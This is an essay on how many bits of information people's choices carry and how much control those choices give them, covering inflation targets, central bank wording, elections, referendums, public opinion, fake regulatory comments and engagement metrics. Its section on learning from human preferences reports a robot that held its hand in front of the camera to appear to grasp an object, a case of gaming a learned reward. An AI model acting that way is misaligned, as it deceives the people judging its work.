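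Voters can still influence the inflation target through the politicians they elect. After New Zealand's government changed in 1996, the central bank got a new agreement on its target, according to *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*. The legislation Douglas described to Parliament in 1988 would still let future politicians interfere with the bank's objective, but they would have to do it publicly. He said it would stop them from interfering "without facing the full force of public scrutiny", as Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* quotes him.

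A defender of the present arrangement could reply that people want stable prices and leave the figure to specialists, as a patient wants to recover and leaves the dose to a doctor. That is a reasonable way to delegate. The public then contributes the aim, and officials choose the number they think serves it.

### The interest rate and the words

Central banks also send signals by describing what they are likely to do next. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured how US asset prices changed around the Federal Open Market Committee's announcements from 1990 to 2004. They used half-hour and one-hour windows, so that other news was unlikely to explain the changes. To separate surprises from what investors expected, they used futures contracts that pay out according to the average interest rate for the month. In June 2003, for example, the committee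 cut its rate by a quarter of a point. Many investors had expected half a point, so the cut counted as a surprise tightening of 0.13 points.

The largest reaction in the Treasury market came on 28 January 2004. The committee left its rate unchanged, which carried no bits because everyone had expected it, but replaced a phrase about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" with one about being "patient". Within half an hour, yields on two-year and five-year government bonds had risen by 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points. The new phrase is 77 characters long, or about 77 bits by the count used for the copy typist, but investors reacted to its implication that rates would rise sooner.

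Gürkaynak and colleagues could not explain the reactions across all the announcements by surprises in the rate alone. They needed a second factor, the expected path of rates over the following year, which moved mostly when the committee changed its wording. That factor accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year yields. They did not conclude that the rate is unimportant, since investors act on a rate change when they come to expect it, and the committee's words shift those expectations because it controls the rate. The study covers bond yields, not inflation or jobs, but counting only the target and the rate decisions will still understate the signal a central bank sends.

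### Nine hundred judgements

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a different kind of setpoint to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one closer to what she wants. A program fits a scoring formula to her choices, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn a high score. As the robot improves, it produces new clips, and the program shows her the pairs where its estimates of her preference disagree most.

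The robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls them 900 bits, and DeepMind (2017) reports around 900 pieces of feedback. These accounts come from the same collaboration. The person could pick the better of two clips, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them, so her answers were not strictly yes-or-no. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. If so, each comparison with a clear winner conveys at most 0.71 bits about what the person wants, and 900 of them convey at most about 640. The judges were the researchers, who knew exactly what they were looking for.

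The robot also accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, run much faster than real time. The clips total 30 to 60 minutes, so the judges saw about 1 per cent of it. Their answers determined which movement the robot should aim for, and the robot learned nearly everything about how to move from the simulated physics. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for a backflip by hand. The formula is a few lines long, and they found the resulting backflip less elegant than the one trained on the judges' answers.

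The learning process fills in whatever a judge leaves unspecified, sometimes badly. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the judgements at the start instead of throughout training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

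Since then developers have begun to write the target out in words. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare pairs of answers, replacing many of the human judgements. By 2025 and 2026 Anthropic was training its Claude models with a long document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI was training models to reason about the text of written policies. A document of 10,000 words contains about 50,000 bits by the copy typist's measure, far more than 900 bits, but a model can apply it to any number of comparisons. The model's understanding of the words comes mostly from text that other people wrote for other reasons.

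### The bits that built the mechanism

One objection to these examples is that a setpoint seems to control a lot with few bits only because the count leaves out the bits that went into the mechanism. A thermostat's dial takes 4 bits, but engineers had to design the sensor, the rule and the furnace, just as somebody had to build the machine behind the "go" button. On this view, if those bits were counted, influence would be roughly proportional to bits.

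Engineers had to make choices, but how many bits those choices took depends on what else they might have built. Ashby illustrated this with an exercise about a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each of which can have any of ten intensities, designing it takes about 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three finished designs, her choice takes 1.6 bits. Ashby's point was that nobody can say how much design a machine contains without saying which alternatives the designer chose from. The mechanism therefore doesn't contain a fixed number of bits that could be added to the total.

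People also did not supply all of the information. The sensor's readings come from the room, and the backflipping robot's experience came from simulated physics. The engineers got their skill partly from teachers, books and their own genes. Ashby traced the chain of regulators that make other regulators back to natural selection. To count only human bits, we have to cut this chain somewhere, and the total depends on where we cut it.

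Influence is still not proportional to bits even if we count the bits used in construction, as in the example of the store with a password. If a million households use the same 1,000-bit thermostat design and each sets a 4-bit dial, people supply about 4 million bits. Over a year, the thermostats make 36.5 billion bits of corrections, or about 9,000 for each bit supplied.

The objection is still right that the person at the dial does not do everything herself, so there is a question of how to divide the credit. Suppose a warm room is worth $100 to a family, and the room stays cold without both an engineer to design the system and a resident to set the dial. If each person's credit is what would be lost without her, the engineer and the resident each get $100, which adds up to twice what the room is worth. Dividing the $100 requires a rule about joint work, and counting bits doesn't provide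 one. If the engineer supplied 1,000 bits and the resident 4, it doesn't follow that the resident should get 40 cents.

It helps to separate what people did from what they can still change. The engineers who designed a house's heating are part of the explanation for why it is warm, but if they have retired, they have no further say in its temperature, however many bits they once supplied. The people who can still change it are the resident and anyone who can alter the sensor, the rule or the range of the dial. Similarly, Douglas's remark is part of the history of Canada's inflation target, but the government and bank that renewed the target chose to keep it at 2 per cent until 2031.

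### Choosing the number without understanding the mechanism

A resident can control the temperature without knowing how a furnace works. Ashby described a radio owner who knows nothing about its circuits but knows which switch position gives which result, and he counted the owner's choice as an act of design. The owner needs each position to keep giving the same result, or a way to find out when it no longer does.

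To achieve what the minister intended, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had to know how accurately the statistics measured inflation. If they overstated it by a full point, holding the measured rate between 0 and 1 per cent would have meant that prices were actually flat or falling by up to 1 per cent a year. An official who took the target literally would have followed the instruction but missed its purpose. A resident can check a thermostat with a thermometer, or turn the dial and see what happens, but a country can't easily try 6 per cent inflation for a few years to find out whether its target still works.

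People who can choose the number but can't alter the mechanism also depend on whoever can alter it. A technician who recalibrates the sensor by two degrees changes the room's temperature at every setting, although the resident still has 16 choices, or 4 bits. The mechanism also has effects that the dial doesn't show, such as noise, smoke and the fuel bill. These are familiar with a furnace, but when nobody understands how a mechanism reaches its target, people may learn of its other effects only afterwards, as the researchers did with the robot that seemed to be grasping.

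Ashby hoped that amplification would one day let people build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He advised its designers to remember that they were drawing on outside sources, and its users to forget this, as a workman does with a power tool. The workman can safely forget because somebody else can still repair the tool.

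## What an election result carries

On 13 January 2024 nearly 14 million people in Taiwan cast valid votes for one of three presidential candidates. Lai Ching-te won with 40 per cent, ahead of Hou Yu-ih with 33.5 and Ko Wen-je with 26.5. To someone who knew those shares but not how any particular person had voted, each ballot held 1.57 bits, so the ballots together held about 22 million bits.

Counting the ballots reduces them to three totals. There are about 97 trillion ways to divide the votes among three candidates, so an exact count holds at most 47 bits. The winner's name holds at most 1.58 bits, and usually less because people have seen the polls. If forecasters had given the three candidates chances of 85, 13 and 2 per cent, the winner's name would have carried 0.7 bits on average. With eight equally popular candidates, the same voters would have sent 42 million bits, and the winner's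 name would have carried at most 3.

Much of what counting discards is information nobody should have, such as which neighbour voted for whom. But the loss also limits what a government can learn from the result. Counting can't add information about voters' wishes, so the winner's name conveys at most 1.58 bits about what 14 million people want on housing, wages and defence combined.

### Three bits and a four-year wait

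Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, uses this arithmetic to argue for reform. Tang treats democracy as a communication technology with bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is how much each citizen can communicate to the community and to decision-makers, and latency is how long the citizen has to wait. A referendum provides one bit and a vote for one of eight candidates provides three, and the next vote is four years away. Decisions reach people quickly, so Tang compares the system to an internet connection with a fast download and hardly any upload.

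The remedies Tang lists are petitions, participatory budgets (in which residents choose how to spend part of a public budget), hackathons and referendums. Taiwanese officials use the government website join.gov.tw to consult the public in rounds of a week to 60 days, which in Tang's terms raises the bit rate of democracy.

The complaint about latency is the stronger half of the argument. A pandemic can run its whole course between two elections, and the earlier example of three drifting quantities showed how far things can move in a four-year term. More bandwidth is harder to use. If each of Taiwan's voters sent the government 100 words, the messages would contain about 8 billion bits. An official reading at 45 bits a second, the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's table, would need almost six years without sleep to finish. Someone, or some program, has to compress the messages before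 anyone can act on them. A participatory budget does this openly by producing a list of funded projects, while a consultation that ends in a civil servant's summary leaves the compression to that person.

### The power to dismiss

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the purpose of elections was to let a majority dismiss a government without bloodshed. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) argued that political theory should ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers this way. Since Plato, it had wrongly asked who should rule. He did not claim that the majority would usually be right. He thought that the people never actually rule, but that they have some qualification to judge a government's decisions because they live with the consequences.

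Whether a government stays or goes is one bit of information, and Popper wanted that bit to be as clear as possible. He opposed proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. Proportional elections have many more possible results than two-party ones, so they can carry more bits about what voters think. But they often lead to coalitions, in which no party is fully responsible, and a party that most voters have turned against may stay in office by finding a small partner. Popper preferred two parties and an election day that worked as a "Day of Judgment".

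The evidence on this trade-off is mixed. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999), in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, review studies by G. Bingham Powell and his collaborators. They found that electoral systems that tend to produce single-party majorities make it clearer who is responsible, and that votes there depend more on how the economy has done. However, the resulting governments are further from the views of the middle voter, so Popper's clearer verdict seems to come with a government that resembles the voters less.

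The American political scientist William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By populism he meant the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law (Cato Institute, *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*). Riker thought voting could not reveal such a will. If the people "speak in meaningless tongues", he wrote, they cannot make the law that frees them (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

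His argument relied on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whoever chooses the order of votes can therefore make any option win, a power discussed in the section on vetoes.

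Even when voters have a clear collective ranking, an election result may not show it. Before the Taiwanese election, the parties of Hou and Ko tried to agree on a joint ticket and failed. If all of Ko's voters preferred Hou to Lai, Hou would have beaten Lai by 60 to 40 in a two-way race. If half of them preferred Lai, Lai would have won by 53 to 47. Voters could mark only their first choice, so the result is consistent with both possibilities.

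The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, objects that Riker treats a possibility as if it were the norm. Researchers have since found that political opinion is roughly one-dimensional. If voters and options can be placed on one line from left to right, and each voter prefers options nearer to her own position, cycles like the one above cannot occur, and the option closest to the middle voter beats every other. How much we can learn from a result about what people want therefore depends on the question as well as the voting system.

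Riker did not want to abolish elections. He thought they provided "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" that might still prevent tyranny. DBx (2021), in *Quotation of the Day*, takes this wording from a book by John Mueller. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that this defense of elections fails. One difficulty is that the votes that dismiss a government come from the same process that Riker called meaningless.

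A veto can work if it is partly random, but not if it is entirely random. Suppose a president values a second term at 100 and a corrupt deal at 20. If voters dismiss 40 per cent of honest presidents and 70 per cent of corrupt ones, taking the deal lowers the expected value of her second term by 30, so she turns it down. If they dismiss half of all presidents regardless of conduct, the deal doesn't reduce her chance of a second term. This random verdict has the higher entropy, a full bit, but no deterrent effect. If half of all presidents were corrupt, the other verdict would carry only 0.07 bits about whether a president was honest, but it would still deter her.

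### One vote, many decisions

Przeworski, Stokes and Manin distinguish two ways elections might make governments act for voters. In the mandate view, voters choose among programmes and the winner carries out the programme they chose. In the accountability view, voters judge a government's record, and governments behave well because they expect to be judged.

Mandates are weak because nobody can enforce them. Przeworski and colleagues found no democracy that legally bound politicians to their platforms, and courts in several countries had rejected citizens' suits over broken promises. Voters had to wait 3.7 years on average for the next legislative election. There are good reasons not to bind politicians to their promises, since conditions change and voters may want a government to break a promise that no longer makes sense.

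Accountability has its own problem, which they illustrate with a small game. A government chooses between two policies, S and E. S is worth 5 to voters in good times and 1 in bad times, while E is worth 3 in both. The government gains slightly more than 1 from choosing the policy that is better for voters and 3 from choosing the other, and re-election is worth 2 to it.

If voters can see whether times are good or bad, they can demand 5 in good times and 3 in bad times. The government then does best by serving them, because slightly more than 1 plus 2 is more than 3. But if only the government can see this, voters have to set a single standard for both.

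1. If they demand 3, the government can choose E in good times, collect its private gain of 3 and still win re-election. Voters get 3 whatever the conditions.
2. If they demand 5, the government serves them in good times. In bad times it can't meet the standard, so it takes what it can before it loses office, and voters get 1.

When good and bad times are equally likely, voters get 3 on average with either standard and 4 if they know the conditions. One more bit a term, telling them the conditions, would therefore raise their average by 1, but it has to travel from the government to the voters. Petitions and referendums would not supply it, because they carry bits from the voters to the government. This is why Przeworski and colleagues regard the opposition as a second agent of the voters, with its own reasons to watch the government and report what it finds.

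Voters may also want to use the same vote to choose the best government for the next term and to punish the current one for its record. A president who knows that voters will replace her with any promising challenger has less reason to behave well, and if voters always believe the challenger is better, the election gives her no reason to.

Voters judge a whole term with one vote, so they also cannot judge most decisions separately. The book's example is a sugar subsidy that cost each American $5.75 a year and gave the industry $1.5 billion. Few people would change their vote over $5.75, or spend time finding out about it. The industry's political committee had given an average of $13,473 to each of the 61 senators who supported the subsidy, and $1,461 to each of the 35 who opposed it. These averages do not prove that money bought votes, because the donations may have gone to senators who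 already supported sugar, but they do show that the industry was following the issue.

### Sharks on the ballot

Accountability also fails if voters punish a government for things it didn't do. Achen and Bartels (2004) reported in *Blind Retrospection* that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving some resorts with three-quarters of their rooms empty in high season. According to the paper, President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote that November fell by about 3 percentage points in four beach counties compared with the rest of the state. In the beach towns of Ocean County, one of the four, the loss was about 13 points.

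Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, reproduced the county figure, at 3.2 points, and then tested how much it depended on the choices made in the analysis. Across all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, the president's party lost an average of 0.5 points in the county where the attack happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. For New Jersey in 1916, they ran 396 versions of the county analysis, changing which counties counted as affected, which one to leave out and how to allow for party machines. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 per cent of the versions and not statistically significant in 74 per cent.

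The result for towns was less robust. The original analysis left out Sea Side Park on the assumption that the town had split in two, but its boundaries had not changed. Including it cut the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6. When Fowler and Hall used beach towns in all four counties, the difference was 0.4 points in Wilson's favour.

They also compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent shark attack. A sound method would have found a statistically significant effect in about 5 per cent of these elections. The original method found one in 27 per cent, and in 32 per cent the effect was as large as in New Jersey. Coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to shark attacks.

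Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because the attacks caused great economic damage and people explicitly blamed the president. They used New Jersey's political history to defend their choices, and said their critics had misread how towns reported votes at the time and so had used inaccurate data. They still put the county effect at 2 to 4 points, and said the comparisons in other elections showed only that many things influence voters.

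That last reply misses the point, as the statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019). If the method often finds large effects where there were no sharks, finding one in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks were the cause. He thinks the data are consistent with both an effect and no effect. Political scientists were still publishing on the case a decade after the reanalysis, in *Beaches or Boarding* (2026).

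The sharks are therefore a poor basis for pessimism about voters. Achen and Bartels also rely on a study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, in which voters seemed to punish the party in power most of the time. But a voter who punishes a government during a drought may be judging its response. Mistakes by some voters change the winner only in a close race. Any votes Wilson lost because of the sharks did not change the result in New Jersey, which his opponent won by more than 10 points.

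### One bit for leaving, eight answers on how

In June 2016 the United Kingdom held a referendum on whether to remain in the European Union or leave it. About 17.4 million people voted to leave and 16.1 million to remain, a split of 51.9 to 48.1 per cent. Because the vote was so evenly divided, each ballot carried almost exactly one bit. Together, the 33.5 million ballots produced a one-bit result, either leave or remain. If the chance of a leave victory had been one in four beforehand, learning that leave had won would have given two bits.

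The result changed the country's trade, migration and law, and ended the career of the prime minister who had called the vote, but it did not settle what leaving would involve. Voters had chosen only between remaining and leaving, and leaving the EU could mean staying in its single market, staying only in its customs union (which removes tariffs between members and sets common tariffs on imports from elsewhere), or leaving both.

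On 27 March 2019, two days before the original departure date, members of the House of Commons voted on eight proposals and could support as many as they liked. The Speaker announced these totals.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public vote on any deal | 268 | 295 |
| Leave, with a customs union | 264 | 272 |
| Labour's plan, with a customs union and close ties to the single market | 237 | 307 |
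| Leave, but stay in the single market with a customs arrangement | 188 | 283 |
| Cancel departure if the alternative is no deal | 184 | 293 |
| Leave without a deal | 160 | 400 |
| Leave without a deal but seek temporary trade arrangements | 139 | 422 |
| Stay in the single market without a customs union | 65 | 377 |

Each member answered eight yes-or-no questions, giving up to 8 bits, whereas a voter in 2016 had answered one. The members had more bandwidth and expertise than the voters, but the House approved none of the proposals. Two days later it rejected the government's withdrawal agreement for the third time. On 1 April it voted again on four of the proposals and rejected them all, the customs union by only three votes.

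The referendum showed that more people preferred leaving to staying, but each of them could have had a different form of leaving in mind. A majority may not have preferred any particular form to staying. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 48 want to stay, 26 want to leave with a customs union and 26 want to leave without one. If 3 in each group of 26 would rather stay than leave the other group's way, staying beats both forms of leaving by 51 to 49. The bit in the result would still be accurate about how people voted.

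Most people agree that they want stable prices, and they leave the inflation figure to officials. A defender of the referendum could argue that it likewise set only the aim and left the details to Parliament, but here people disagreed about the goal itself. The general election of December 2019 broke the deadlock by giving one party a large majority. The country left the EU in January 2020 and was outside the single market and the customs union a year later.

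### More or less

Sometimes a few bits are enough to carry what people want, because they get to send them again. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat. People don't need to know the right level of defence spending. They only need to notice whether there is too much or too little of it. The model has one central equation:

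R = P* − P

P is the current level of policy, P* is the level the public would like, and R is the public's relative preference, which is positive when people want more and negative when they want less. Pollsters can measure R without asking for P*. A long-running American survey, for example, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems.

Under the model, R should fall when policy rises and P* stays the same, because the public has got some of what it asked for. Researchers test this by checking for a negative relationship between the level of spending and the public's demand for more. If politicians listen, policy should also rise after periods of high R, which researchers test by checking for a positive relationship between that demand and later changes in spending.

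American defence spending followed both patterns around 1980. In 1980, more than half of Americans in the survey said the country spent too little on defence. The government then raised spending steeply, and by the middle of the decade fewer than one in five still said so. Opinion changed even though most people could not have named the size of the defence budget.

Stuart Soroka and Wlezien later compared Britain with the United States in *Opinion–Policy Dynamics* (2005). They found that the British public responded to changes in spending at least as clearly as the American public did, but British governments followed public preferences less closely than American ones. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), which adds Canada, they attribute such differences to institutions. Federalism weakens the public's response because voters find it harder to tell which government spent the money. Governments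 in parliamentary systems respond less to the public because the cabinet faces fewer checks between elections.

Attitudes to immigration are a more recent example. In Gallup polls, 28 per cent of Americans wanted less immigration in 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term. This rose to 55 per cent in 2024, after crossings at the Mexican border had reached record levels under Joe Biden, and fell to 30 per cent in 2025, when Trump was back in office and crossings were at their lowest for decades. People may have been reacting to the number of crossings, which would fit the model, or to news coverage, or to which party held the White House.

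*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), by Mary Layton Atkinson, James Stimson and two colleagues, addresses that ambiguity. They found that on issues where the parties regularly disagree, opinion moves against whichever party holds the presidency, as if people used the party in power as a rough guide to policy. On such issues, the signal may reflect who is president more than what the government spends. They also found issues on which opinion does not behave like a thermostat. Support for equal treatment of women and of gay people rose for decades whoever was in power, and policy that moved in the same direction did not lead people to want less of it.

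The thermostat theory has also held up poorly when applied to support for democracy itself. Christopher Claassen's *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020) used surveys from 135 countries and reported that public support for democracy falls when a country becomes more democratic and rises when it becomes less so. Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt then pointed out that estimates of public support combined from so many different surveys are very uncertain, and that Claassen's analysis had treated them as exact. When they accounted for the uncertainty, the data no longer supported the effect.

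### When a few bits are enough

The thermostatic model works best where the Brexit referendum failed, in getting from one-bit answers to a specific policy. Suppose the public would like spending of 50, the government currently spends 30, and each "more" or "less" moves it by 5. Four one-bit messages bring spending to 50, although nobody named that figure. This takes four years if people can answer once a year, but 16 if they can answer only at elections held every four years, and by then they may want something else.

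The size of the response matters as well. A government that changed policy by 40 after each message would keep jumping between 30 and 70, and the public would always be asking for more or less. "Leave" could have meant "somewhat less integration than now", and a government acting like a thermostat would have reduced integration a little and asked again. Britain could not easily do this, because membership ends all at once.

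The number of separate questions matters most. If ten budgets are each too high or too low, the government needs an answer about each one, only 10 bits in total, to know which to raise, and cannot work this out from a single verdict of "more". A survey with 15 spending questions and three possible answers to each collects at most 24 bits from a respondent, so 2,000 respondents supply fewer than 50,000 bits. Taiwanese voters sent more than 400 times as many bits but told their new president far less about any one budget. Officials can learn more from the survey's fewer bits because each answer is about one thing that an official can change.

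But a survey can't compel anyone. Soroka and Wlezien argue that politicians respond to surveys because they expect to face voters again. In their account, a government that ignores whether the public wants more or less of a policy risks losing office, so Popper's single bit gives officials a reason to read the other 50,000. Between elections, officials also receive millions of petitions, comments and messages, many of them not individually written.

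## High-volume input with little preference in it

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and accept public comments before adopting it. This proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office announced that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

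### Comments without commenters

About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported the repeal. An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on them (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021), or about 49 cents each. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), these companies were meant to attract real comments with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they invented comments and signed them with real people's names without asking. One company used personal details stolen in a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Internal documents gave the campaign's aim as "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman.

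There was fraud on the other side too. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under fake names, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million fake comments in favour. In total, about 8.5 million fake comments supported the repeal and 9.3 million opposed it.

By raw count, the student would be a very influential citizen. If his software picked each name at random from a million possibilities, each comment would carry about 20 bits, and all 7.7 million would carry about 150 million. Nearly all of those bits only specify names, and the only preference the comments convey is one student's support for net neutrality.

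In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel, then at Stanford University, tried to recover the real opinions among the comments by setting aside form letters and duplicates. Of the roughly 800,000 comments that remained, 99.7 per cent opposed repealing the net neutrality rules. People who write their own letter to a regulator feel strongly about the subject, so they are a poor sample of the public, but their comments do express their own views. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017.

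### Letters from an AI-powered platform

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets a handful of comments on an item. This time it got more than 20,000 emails against the fees. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed that they were all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing letters to officials.

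Planning Magazine reports that the district's staff were suspicious and contacted roughly 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unwitting senders could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten.

AI's role is also unclear. The chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that AI did not write these letters, though other campaigns were using the tool to write letters, and the district never definitively concluded that it had. He would not explain how the company identified and contacted the senders.

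The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5, so two switched votes would have reversed the result. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of an earlier version of the newspaper's story, mentions other possible causes. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost.

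The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), which calls for prosecutors to investigate, describes two similar cases elsewhere. In the Bay Area, a campaign against clean air rules used a platform called Speak4, and ten residents said the emails in their names were forgeries. In North Carolina, some people whose names appeared on CiviClick emails in favour of a gas pipeline knew nothing about them. The piece does not show how much of the text AI wrote in either case.

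AI could still worsen the old problem of mass letter campaigns. If 20,000 people send the same 200-word letter, an official can recognise it, read it once and note how many people sent it. At one bit per character, the text holds about 1,000 bits, however many copies arrive. If a program rewrites the letter for each sender, the texts could together hold up to 20 million bits. The official then has 20,000 letters to read and learns no more about what the senders want than she would from the form letter. She may learn less, because she can no longer see that one organiser wrote them all.

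Even the number of comments can be wrong. More than 200 federal agencies take comments through regulations.gov. Until September 2026, its form asked anyone who attached a file how many people the file represented, and the site added any answer up to 999,999 to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had been citing 500,000 comments on a plan to change how the government manages grants, but the site had posted only 164,654. A maintenance order for a single model of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted.

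### Volume and detail

Fake comments do less damage if officials ignore the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who used to read public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They think a high count can be a rough measure of support but may hide the few comments with information that could improve a rule. Courts do expect an agency to answer significant objections and can strike down a rule if it doesn't, so one engineer who points out a mistake in a cost estimate may influence the rule more than a million postcards.

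In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla of George Washington University and three colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency. They found the agency less responsive to the campaigns than to long, technical comments. That protects its rules from paid campaigns, but it also favours organisations that can afford lawyers and scientists. A family living near a power plant may have a strong preference about its smoke but no technical comment to make.

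The law review article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* goes further and calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought". It finds nothing good in fake comments, but argues that the alarm comes from misunderstanding the procedure's purpose. If the purpose is to collect facts and arguments, an argument's usefulness doesn't depend on who signs it or how many times it is submitted. This is a fair defence of federal rulemaking. It works less well for the air district, whose elected and appointed board members have more reason to count their opponents.

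High-volume input also uses up attention. Marcum and Paine calculate that regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments on proposed rules a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals attract most of them. The EPA deals with mass campaigns by posting one representative letter for thousands of identical ones. A recent rule on which waters federal law protects drew 121,798 comments, and the EPA posted 2,095, including 47 such letters. This method works only if the copies are recognisable.

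### What a click says

Genuine input can also be misleading about what people want. Someone may reply to a post because it made her angry, click on a headline to find out what it means, or watch a video she would rather have skipped. Platforms that recommend posts usually give each kind of behaviour a weight and add up the results, so somebody has to decide how much a reply counts relative to a click.

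Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to learn those weights and tried it on the notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. The method relies on an anchor signal, a rare, explicit action whose meaning they were willing to trust.

1. Treat value as something nobody can observe. Each notification either had value to the user who got it or it did not, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it did, given everything she then did.
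2. Choose the anchor. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the method assumes that nobody presses it on one she values.
3. Map which actions depend on which. A user has to click on or open a notification before she can reply to the tweet. People who have done so are also more likely to press "See less often", probably because they now know what the tweet says.
4. Estimate how often people press the button on notifications they don't value, separately for those they looked at and those they didn't. This requires a comparison between notifications sent at random, assumed to have no value, and notifications picked by Twitter's algorithm, half of which are assumed to have value.
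5. See how often the button goes with each other action. The more rarely people press it on tweets they reply to, for example, the stronger a reply is as evidence of value.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose users click on 4 per cent of random notifications and 7 per cent of those the algorithm picked. Out of 1,000 picked notifications, 500 have no value and get 20 clicks, the same rate as random ones. The other 50 clicks must be on the 500 with value. Suppose users press "See less often" on 4 of the 70 notifications they clicked. All 4 must be among the 20 without value, so people press the button on a fifth of the unwanted notifications they click. If they press it on only 2 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then a tenth of those had no value, so a notification that gets a reply has a 90 per cent chance of having value.

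Leaving out step 3 can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose users press the button on 1 per cent of all picked notifications, which is 2 per cent of those without value, and on nearly 6 per cent of the ones they clicked. The number of worthless clicked notifications would then have to be almost three times the total number clicked. The simplest version of the paper's model fails in this way, giving clicked notifications a −1.19 probability of having value. The table compares the full model with one that leaves out only the link between looking at a notification and pressing the button. Both start from a 50 per cent chance that a notification has value.

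| What the user did | Chance of value, link left out | Chance of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Watched the video | 25 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Followed a link | 32 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Replied | 57 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Retweeted | 72 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Lingered more than 20 seconds | 30 per cent | 99 per cent |

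In the full model, a click removes 0.07 bits of uncertainty about whether the user valued the notification. A reply removes 0.64 bits, and a retweet removes 0.74 bits, about eleven times as much as a click.

The mathematics guarantees a single answer only if the button used as the anchor meets three conditions. People must press it at different rates for notifications they value and ones they don't, whatever else they did. Their other actions must not depend on whether they pressed it. Once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks and views must give no further information about value. The last two conditions seem reasonable for a button that people press after making up their minds.

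Several of the inputs are guesses, though. One is the starting probability of 50 per cent, although Milli and colleagues argue that it changes only the scale of the scores. The assumption that random notifications are worthless matters more. They call this comparison a rough heuristic, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons other than value, and the model would then give clicks too much credit. Even the full model produced a slightly negative probability for users who turned notifications off, and they rounded it up to zero.

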